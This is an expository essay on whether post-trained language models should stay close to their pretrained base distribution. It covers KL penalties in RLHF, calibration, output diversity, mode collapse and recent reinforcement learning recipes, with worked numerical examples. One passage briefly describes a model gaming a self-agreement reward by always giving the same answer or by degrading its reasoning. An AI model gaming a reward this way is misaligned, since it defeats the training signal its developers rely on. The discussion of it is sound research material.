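# Whether a post-trained language model should remain faithful to its pretrained base distribution

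## The base distribution and four ways of being faithful to it

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, which produces a base model that predicts text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests, and this changes the probabilities. Assistants often become overconfident in their answers, and they tend to give much the same answer each time where a base model would give many. Researchers disagree about how much these changes matter and which properties of the original probabilities post-training should preserve.

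### From the next token to a whole text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a longer passage. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives 0.9 to "Paris", and that after "Paris" it gives 0.8 to a full stop. The continuation "Paris." then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a prompt x and a continuation made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

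p(y₁, y₂, y₃, … | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This is the chain rule of probability, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses to reduce modelling whole sequences to predicting one token at a time. The products should add up to 1 over all finite texts, but they can fall short because, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, some sets of next-token probabilities assign some of the total probability to texts that never end. The base distribution is the full collection of these probabilities, for every possible continuation of every prompt. Nobody can write it all down, so one can only draw samples from it or look up the probability it gives a particular text.

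Pretraining adjusts the network to make real text probable. The penalty for a document, its log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. That probability is a product of token probabilities, so the penalty is a sum with one term per token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) starts from this decomposition to explain why base models give sensible probabilities. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 30% of the writers who begin a sentence in a certain way finish it with a certain word, the ideal predictor gives that word a probability of 30%.

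Predicting varied text also means predicting varied writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) observes that a model needs some representation of how Barack Obama talks to continue one of his speeches, and one of each participant to continue a forum thread. Calling a language model a simulator means viewing it as able to continue text the way any of the many writers and characters in its training data would. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas (2022) and the pseudonymous janus (2022).

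### What post-training changes

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. When the prompt is a transcript in which an "Assistant" replies helpfully to a user, the most likely continuation is another helpful reply. An early version of this technique placed fourteen such conversations before the user's question. Prompting this way leaves the network unchanged, while post-training modifies it, mostly by four methods.

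Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts paired with desired responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model still predicts text, but the text comes from a far narrower source.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The language model no longer has a set of frequencies to match. If one response scores best, the model maximizes the reward by giving that response every time. Developers often limit this tendency by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

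Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), bypasses the reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether an answer is correct or a test passes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers chose this method because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training set, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

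Current pipelines chain several of these together. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Two of its lines, Think (which writes out reasoning before answering) and Instruct (which answers directly), go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Between pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and any post-training, the developers ran a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage that deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. This complicates the idea of a base model, because the base distribution of a model like this already leans towards that of an assistant.

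### Measuring the change

Take a question with three possible answers, and a post-trained model that has become much surer of the first.

| Answer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 |

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results:

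0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.3) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.529 − 0.106 − 0.046 ≈ 0.38

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its value also depends on the direction in which it is computed. Weighting by the base model's probabilities instead and inverting the ratios gives about 0.56. This value is larger because it gives heavy weight to the loss of B and C, which the base model gave half the time and the post-trained model rarely gives.

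Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Here it falls from about 1.03 nats in the base model to about 0.38 in the post-trained model, which matches the divergence only by coincidence. These entropies correspond to about 2.8 equally likely answers for the base model and about 1.5 for the post-trained model.

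Entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability. A model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same entropy as the base model, but its most likely answer would be different and its divergence from the base model would be about 0.27.

### Four senses of fidelity

In the strictest sense, a model is faithful if its probabilities are close to the base model's on all prompts. A model that matched the base model perfectly would inherit everything else about it, good and bad, but one that matches it almost everywhere may not. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each token of the trained versions' solutions to competition mathematics problems, it measured how far the trained model's probabilities diverged from the base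 model's, using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

The trained models were nonetheless much better at the problems. When the team generated solutions with the base model but swapped in a small fraction of the trained model's tokens, they gradually recovered the gains. Swapping a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered performance to the base level. So a low average divergence is weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. By the same measure, SFT changed a much larger share of positions. Closeness on mathematics also doesn't establish closeness on other prompts. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, post-trained models continue text outside the chat format much as base models do, although their coin-flip experiment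 found an exception.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the things to which it gives 80% probability turn out to be true. This definition does not involve the base model. If A is right half the time over many questions like the one in the table, the base model is calibrated and the post-trained model is overconfident. If A is right 90% of the time, the post-trained model is calibrated instead. The divergence between the two models is 0.38 nats in both cases.

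For free-form answers, probabilities have to be combined by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated by this test. In one family built on the base model Mistral-7B, the version trained with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version with DPO added, which was significantly miscalibrated. But base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when prompted to reason step by step before answering, so copying the base model would not have ensured good calibration there.

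Other training can also improve calibration without copying the base model. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trained base models on data with many legitimate answers, such as survey responses and random draws. In 9 of 15 comparisons, the resulting model was better calibrated than both the base model and the developer's own assistant. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which rewards a model so that agreement among its sampled answers tracks their correctness.

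Diversity is how much a model's responses vary when someone repeats the same request. Its characteristic failure is mode collapse, in which output concentrates on a few responses when many would be acceptable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen responses per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and measured how much they differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, Instruct kept 34% of the base model's diversity, Think 38% and RL-Zero 93%. Wording and meaning can vary separately. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

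A model can have highly diverse outputs and still be poorly calibrated. The reshuffled model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, is as diverse as the base model, but if A is right half the time and C a fifth of the time, it is overconfident in C. Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish covering the valid outputs from matching their proportions. A model that simulates a fair coin but writes "heads" nine times in ten covers both outcomes but in the wrong proportions.

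Breadth as a simulator is a model's ability to write in somebody else's voice when the context calls for it. A model can lose diversity on ordinary requests and keep this breadth. For example, it might answer every plain request in the same even tone but, given three pages of a sailor's diary, continue it convincingly as the sailor. Another model might have diversity without breadth, writing twenty quite different poems that are all recognisably in the voice of the Assistant, the character whose turns a post-trained model writes in a dialogue.

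The closest thing to a measurement of simulation is in-context steerability, Sorensen and colleagues' term for how well a model shifts its output to fit examples in the prompt, such as by predicting a person's survey answers from their earlier ones. Across 76 comparisons, the standard assistants were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability in the same format, they mostly matched or beat their base models, which suggests that post-training damages flexibility in particular. Steerability is still narrower than simulation, since a model might predict a person's multiple-choice answers well but imitate their prose poorly.

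### Facts, opinions and the limits of the estimate

None of these senses is the same as truthfulness. A base model predicts which text comes next, so an accurate prediction after the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet is more flat-earth prose. Marks and colleagues similarly note that a base model capable of writing good code often writes worse code, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. On questions with one right answer, the same change can therefore move a model away from the base distribution and towards the facts. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) bases a classification on how the task determines whether variation is desirable. Variation among answers to a factual question counts as error, but a user asking for story ideas wants variation.

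Being faithful to the base distribution is also different from agreeing with opinions found on the internet. Suppose 60% of forum posts about a policy support it. A faithful model writes a supportive post about 60% of the time, and a hostile one when the thread so far is hostile. An assistant that always supports the policy agrees with the majority online but no longer follows the distribution. The share of posts that express a view can also differ from the share of people who hold it. Dhingra reviews studies in which models by default lean towards the values of Western, educated, rich societies, partly because the training data are skewed and internet participation is so unequal around the world. A model that copied the proportions in the text perfectly would copy that skew too.

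The base model only approximates the distribution of human text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of base models' own writing with their log loss on human writing. The two should be equal if the model matches the human distribution. The loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the passage went on, but the entropy of generated text kept climbing, because the model continues from its own slightly odd choices and the oddities accumulate. Scale helped little with prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the improvement and found an exponent of around 0 for older model families and around −0.13 for newer ones. They calculate that at an exponent of −0.10, shrinking the gap between entropy and loss tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

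People usually suppress a base model's least likely tokens to get readable text, which lowers entropy and already departs from the base distribution. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy, but Cao and colleagues found that it raises log loss on human text, so the model covers less of what people write. In the largest models, entropy ended up too low. They also prove that a correction could remove the drift in entropy without increasing log loss, though it is impractical to run. So, at least in theory, a model could depart from its base distribution without moving further from human writing.

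### The two positions

On one view, post-training should teach a model to follow instructions while keeping its probabilities calibrated, its range of answers wide and its ability to write as other people intact. Sorensen and colleagues roughly hold this view. They treat lost coverage and steerability as damage to repair, though they also try to improve on the base model where they can.

On the other view, the purpose of post-training is to move the model away from the base distribution. An assistant is a policy, or a rule for choosing actions, and people judge it by its results. Staying close to the statistics of the pretraining text has no value in itself. Where calibration or variety is useful, developers should train for it directly.

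## What the penalty for leaving the base distribution does

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the most direct way to build fidelity into a training objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this penalty determines the goal of training, and that the goal would be a bad one without it.

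### From maximum reward to a Bayesian update

Without the penalty, the optimal model writes only the text with the highest reward, or only the texts that tie for it. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two familiar problems in reinforcement learning, insufficient exploration and a flawed reward, because the model would still collapse if it had explored every possible text or if its reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but they cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

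Korbak and colleagues see two benefits in keeping a full distribution instead of giving the best answer every time, though they concede in a footnote that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. The distribution's probabilities show how uncertain the model is, and people often get better answers by drawing several samples and taking a vote than by using the single most likely output.

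The penalised objective is:

J(π) = average reward of texts sampled from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started as, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the divergence between them, weighted by π's probabilities. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

Finding the best π takes a few lines. Writing both parts as one sum over texts, with r(x) as the reward for text x, gives:

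J(π) = Σ π(x) [ r(x) − β ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ] = −β Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / [ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )

The quantities π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence can't be negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

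The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior times a likelihood, rescaled, gives a posterior. The starting model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood. In some cases the match is exact. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π\* is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A rule against curse words removes every text that contains one and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers can sample from that target without training a model, by generating texts from the starting model and discarding those that break the rule. Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that developers can first decide which distribution they want and then choose a way to approximate it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats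 RLHF as a special case of this distribution matching.

The analogy to Bayesian inference is looser with an ordinary reward model. The scores don't determine how strongly they should count as evidence, so developers set that through β. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings. Two developers with the same starting model and reward can get very different posteriors by using different values of β.

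### The rule behind the formula

Z cancels when one compares two texts x and y:

π\*(x) / π\*(y) = π₀(x) / π₀(y) × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

The odds between two responses change only if their rewards differ. No distribution with the same average reward as π\* has a smaller divergence from π₀, because such a distribution would have a higher J, and π\* maximizes J.

Together these facts suggest that post-training should change the starting distribution only as far as the reward gives reason to. If the reward measures only politeness, the mix of jokes, anecdotes and plain statements among equally polite replies should stay the same. Under this rule, nobody has to list the properties of the base distribution worth keeping, because everything the reward doesn't depend on is kept by default.

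We can check this with the three-answer example from the previous section, in which the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the optimum for several rewards and values of β, with its divergence from the base model in nats.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
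| 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.000003 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1.2, 0 | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 0.9999 | almost 0 | 1.20 |

In the first row, a checker accepts A and B and rejects C. The formula multiplies the weights of A and B by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and leaves C's unchanged. After rescaling, C has almost no probability, and A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3, as the norm requires. A smaller β would only make C rarer. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base distribution conditioned on the answer being correct.

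But if the penalty is exactly zero, every mixture of A and B has an average reward of 1, including all A and all B, so nothing in the objective favours the base model's ratio. With pass-or-fail rewards, even a tiny penalty is therefore enough to preserve that ratio, at least if training reaches the optimum.

The other rows raise B's reward from 1 to 1.2. A reward model might produce a gap that small because of noise or because people slightly prefer B's wording. At a β of 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of B against A by e², about 7.4, and B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.82. At a β of 0.02, the gap multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, and A appears about once in 13,000 samples.

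Strictly speaking, the last row also satisfies the norm, because the reward favoured B and the distribution moved as far as the reward and β dictated. But the formula doesn't determine what β should be, so someone has to judge whether a reward gap of 0.2 justifies nearly eliminating a good answer. The norm gives little guidance until someone decides how much a unit of reward should count.

### Collapse as the correct solution

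In practice developers often set β very low. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that the objective itself accounts for much of the diversity lost at such settings, which would disappear even with perfect training and unlimited computing power. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely, at the optimum, as another answer with the same probability under the base model.

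A different problem arises when answers earn equal rewards. Suppose a base model proves a theorem by induction 98% of the time and by contradiction 2% of the time, and a checker accepts both proofs. The optimum keeps the ratio at 49 to 1 whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But a base model can fall short of that standard before any post-training. Here the output lacks variety because the penalty preserved the base model's lopsided proportions. Fidelity and diversity therefore conflict in this case, since producing both proofs equally often requires departing from the base model.

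For two answers with different rewards, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely. In the example, that value is 0.2 / ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.39, which gives the second row of the table. With many good answers, there is generally no single value that makes them all equally likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that seems to contradict this. It shows that if the reference model gives every option a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, and the paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can still be negligible. In the last row of the table, C has a probability of around 6 in 10²⁷, so no user will ever see it.

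A natural fix is to reverse the KL divergence in the penalty. The standard penalty, reverse KL, weights differences between the two models by the trained model's probabilities. Forward KL weights them by the reference model's, so it penalises the trained model for abandoning answers the reference model gives. Textbooks therefore say that minimising reverse KL finds one mode and minimising forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting distributions too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match a two-peaked target by minimising either divergence, so the result depends on which target the objective sets.

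Adding a forward penalty to a reward sets a different target:

π(x) = β π₀(x) / (Λ − r(x))

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their ratio stays the same. With rewards of 1, 1.2 and 0, answers A, B and C get probabilities of about 0.21, 0.77 and 0.02 when β is 0.1, and about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.003 when β is 0.02. This penalty lowers A's probability less than the reverse penalty, which cut it to less than one in ten thousand, but the distribution still concentrates on B as β falls. It also gives the wrong answer, C, far more probability than the reverse penalty does. Replacing the KL term with an entropy bonus doesn't help with reward gaps either, because, like the reverse penalty, it turns them into exponential differences in probability.

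The theory describes the end point of training, but an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training may not reach it. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum was to keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Runs that produced only 2 reversed the base model's preference, and runs that produced only 1 exaggerated it unless the base model hardly ever wrote 2. Chance is a plausible cause, since whichever number a model happens to sample more often also gets reinforced more often.

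GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, adjusts the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that those answers are equally likely. In the example with rewards of 1 and 1.2 and a β of 0.1, it would change B's reward to 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.3), about 1.05, and give A and B half the probability each. With this remedy, many runs on the 1-or-2 task learned to produce both numbers about equally often.

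Results on creative questions were weaker. The base model, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 4.01 functionally distinct responses per prompt. Two standard reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, while the remedy averaged 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out, and only slightly. Diversity in meaning, measured separately, fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 for every trained model, including those trained with the remedy.

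*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability under the model, so that rare good outcomes receive a larger reward. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward, so rewards of 1, 1.2 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Developers no longer need a KL penalty to prevent collapse and can use it only to set how close the model stays to the reference model.

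### When the prior outvotes people

So far the complaint has been that the penalty protects too little of the base distribution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, complain that it protects too much. They want a model's answers to match the division of opinion among people. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the share of people who prefer one response to the other:

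share preferring y₁ = exp(r(y₁)) / [ exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ]

Reward maximisation alone loses information about how evenly people's preferences are split, because a response that 51% of people prefer is given every time. With the penalty, and β set to 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose 60% of people would rather have tea suggested than coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten. Coffee's weight is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and tea's is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the trained model suggests coffee 86% of the time. The example already assumes a perfect reward model, so improving the reward model would not change this. The trained model would match people's 60/40 split only if the reference model suggested the two drinks equally often.

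If the reference model favors one answer 99 to 1, its preference outweighs almost any division of opinion. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, which they describe as the near-total disregard of minority preferences. In the drinks example, however, the majority's preference disappears. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with any other f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the reference model's odds stay in the formula.

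To see whether such lopsided odds occur, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probability for one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains some of this, since longer texts generally have much lower probabilities. That weakens the result as evidence about opinions, because a model can express the same view in many wordings, and even a huge ratio between two particular responses reveals little about how often it takes each side.

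Xiao and colleagues replace the KL term with an entropy term, which makes the optimum match people's preferences. The new term would also reward gibberish if it applied to every possible string, so they use the reference model to pick out plausible text and apply the term only there. At a β of 1, this method lowered the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. It also more than doubled Llama-2-7B's average response length and raised its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, from 4.82 to 5.64.

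Xiao and colleagues also specify that the reference model in standard RLHF is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty keeps the assistant close to a model whose distribution already differs from the base model's. If fine-tuning has narrowed the range of answers, a strong penalty keeps it narrow.

### Principle or training aid

On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is justified in its own right. Some alignment researchers reject this and argue that people should work out what they care about and optimise for that. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem could reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. This would produce useful variety, and these researchers see no particular reason why staying close to web text would do so. For a single attempt, they think the model should give the answer that looks best.

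On this account, the penalty has two practical uses: it keeps the model trying different responses during training, and it slows the model's drift towards strange texts on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Any other technique that did both would work as well, and there would be no further reason to stay close to the base distribution.

Defenders of the penalty reply that every reward leaves things out. Human text carries knowledge, habits of reasoning and norms of conduct that nobody has written into a reward function. If the model stays near that text, the reward has to be accurate only for responses that resemble it, which is easier to achieve than accuracy on every possible string. On this view, the base distribution is like a Bayesian prior and the reward is like a reading from an unreliable instrument, which isn't enough reason to discard the prior.

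Korbak and colleagues also point out that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution rather than because it maximises reward. This supports having a target distribution, but it doesn't establish that the target should include the base model's proportions.

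The reply about incomplete rewards is the stronger of the two, but it makes the case for the penalty depend on how incomplete the reward is. A model of human preferences leaves a lot for the prior to cover. When the reward comes from a program that checks a sum, the prior has much less to cover, and only people who want a generative model rather than a policy would still have a reason to preserve the base model's relative probabilities as a goal in itself.

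### What current recipes do

Recent practice partly follows this division. Most open recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The original objective also includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025).

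The Olmo 3 developers removed the KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call this common practice, citing GLM-4.5 and two other recipes, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) likewise gives the standard objective with no KL term. Ettinger and colleagues say that removing the penalty allows freer updates without making training unstable or causing the model to over-optimise its reward. These claims don't establish what happens to the variety of answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity. If that version was also trained without the penalty, this suggests that the loss can be small.

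These recipes still limit change through clipping, which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. But clipping compares the model with its own recent version, not the original, so it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds. At a limit of 20% per round, a probability could grow about sixfold in ten rounds. Clipping also doesn't break ties as a small KL penalty does, so nothing in the objective pulls two equally correct answers back towards their original ratio.

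Other recent work keeps the penalty, often where the reward is narrow or easy to exploit. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses it when training a model to unlearn selected knowledge, which requires leaving everything else unchanged. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains a model without an answer key, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. A model can get that reward by always giving the same answer, so the method removes the direct training signal from the answer tokens and applies the KL penalty to the reasoning. The penalty is summed over tokens, so if the model degrades its reasoning throughout to force agreement, the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

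*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps a KL term in its general objective, but also uses the reference model to set how much suppression is enough for responses known to be bad. The loss pushes such a response down strongly while the model gives it at least as much probability as the reference model does, and only weakly once its probability falls below that level.

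## The argument that departure is the purpose of post-training

Many developers no longer penalise a model for leaving its base distribution when a program can check its answers. Some researchers go further and hold that leaving it is what post-training is for. Their argument has three premises:

1. The base distribution describes what people have written, including falsehoods and abuse, so matching it is not a sensible goal.
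2. Users want the best answer a model can give, and a random draw from its possible answers is usually worse.
3. Training that goes beyond imitating text gives models abilities that imitation alone does not.

### What people wrote, good and bad

Korbak and colleagues start from the problem that base models produce offensive, biased and dishonest text because their training data contain it. Marks and colleagues write that developers don't ultimately want predictive models. Developers pretrain on prediction because predicting text well requires other skills. For instance, a model has to be able to multiply to continue a worked solution that begins with "What is 347 × 28?"

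On this view, the probabilities a model learns in pretraining are a by-product. If 15% of the people who post an answer to a sum get it wrong, the ideal predictor gives a wrong answer 15% of the time. Learning that rate may have taught the model something about how people calculate and make mistakes, but people who use an assistant don't want it to make those mistakes.

This argument is a good reason to reject strict closeness to the base model as a goal, but a weaker reason to give up the other kinds of fidelity. Suppose a base model, asked how to treat a minor burn, gives sound advice 70% of the time, recommends butter 20% of the time and is abusive the remaining 10%. Post-training should remove the butter recommendations and the abuse. But the fact that people write bad advice is no reason for the model to reduce several kinds of sound advice to one, or to sound certain where doctors disagree.

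Calibration doesn't depend on what people wrote, so the argument for departure applies less to it than to diversity. Some of a base model's variety consists of errors and insults, and removing them lowers a diversity score even if the model keeps every answer worth having.

A model's ability to simulate many kinds of writers depends directly on the objectionable text in its training data. A novelist may want a convincing swindler, and a moderator may want to know how a conspiracy theorist would phrase a claim. A model that had never seen such writing would do both badly. Developers want the model to keep its knowledge of how liars write without the Assistant lying to users.

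Such selective changes are hard to make. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. They attribute this to the bird names making a 19th-century Assistant more probable, which also made other 19th-century content more probable. A developer who tries to change one kind of content may therefore change others by accident. This is a practical obstacle for anyone who wants to keep most of the base distribution, and also a reason to be careful about departing from it.

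### The best answer every time

Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it an 80% probability. A model that sampled from its own beliefs would say "Yes" in 80% of runs and "No" in 20%. In a discussion of text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, one alignment researcher argued that the intended behaviour is to say "Probably" every time.

The arithmetic supports this. Claims of this kind are assumed to be true 80% of the time, and a flat "Yes" counts as a stated probability of 100% and a flat "No" as 0%. The last column gives the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better.

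| What the model does | How often it is right | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Yes" in 80% of runs and "No" in 20% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Says "Yes" every time | 80% | 0.20 |
| Says "80% likely" every time | (gives no flat answer) | 0.16 |

The sampling model is right when it says "Yes" to a true claim (0.8 × 0.8) or "No" to a false one (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time. More generally, when a user sees a single response and the reward depends only on that response, the expected reward from sampling is an average of the possible rewards, so it can't exceed the highest one.

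Even people who use base models usually lower the temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and tolerate the odd behaviour this can cause.

The same researcher listed situations in which a fixed answer is worse, such as when the user picks a favourite from several drafts. If each draft has a 20% chance of pleasing the user, ten independent drafts give an 89% chance that at least one will. Ten copies of a single draft with a 30% chance still give only a 30% chance.

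Majority voting also needs variation, because a model that repeats the same reasoning every time gains nothing from voting. If a model reasons its way to the right answer on a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of five samples will be right 68% of the time.

The remaining exception is a model that is unable to put its uncertainty into words. Such a model will probably say "Yes" every time, so a user who wants to know how sure it is has to look at the probabilities it assigns to its answers, which are useful only if post-training has kept them informative. Other users just want a plausible continuation of a text. An assistant told to "complete the following text" does this much worse than a base model, which is one reason to keep base models available.

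An online essay attributed text-davinci-002's collapse onto a few answers to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* retracts that attribution, because several credible sources had told its author that OpenAI did not train the model with RLHF. The observations of the model's behaviour still stand. Other kinds of post-training can evidently have the same effect, so the question of whether users want samples isn't specific to RLHF.

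The premise also depends on there being a best answer. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Agreement between annotators and researchers was 77% in one project and 63% in another. Some of the disagreement is due to carelessness, but some must arise because people want different things. There may still be a best answer for each user, and a model that can't tell which user it is serving could ask, or offer two options in one reply. A model could also provide variety without any randomness by giving the same list of ten different story ideas every time.

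Developers can also build the premise into their tests without noticing. If they choose the strength of the KL penalty by asking people to rate single answers for accuracy, they will choose a setting that suits single factual answers. If they instead showed people three story ideas from each model and asked which set was better, they might choose a stronger penalty. So a developer's choice of a weak penalty is poor evidence that users don't value variety.

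### Decision-maker or model of text

Korbak and colleagues object that reward maximisation treats a language model as a policy, when it should be treated as a generative model that captures a varied distribution. In the setting they analyse, the model writes a single text without any outside interaction along the way.

Critics of this view point out that assistants increasingly query search engines, call other programs and hold conversations. The model's next step should then depend on the results and replies it receives, so matching a distribution over finished texts no longer adequately describes the task. One can still treat the model as a collection of distributions, one for each situation it might be in, but a developer arguably wants the model to put most of its probability on the best action in each situation.

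Both sides can agree on that much and still disagree about what the model is for. If it is a decision-maker acting in the world, learning to predict text was only a step in building it, and closeness to the base distribution matters only when it is useful in practice. But closeness to how people write and reason might matter for its own sake if the model is something people consult for human knowledge and common sense.

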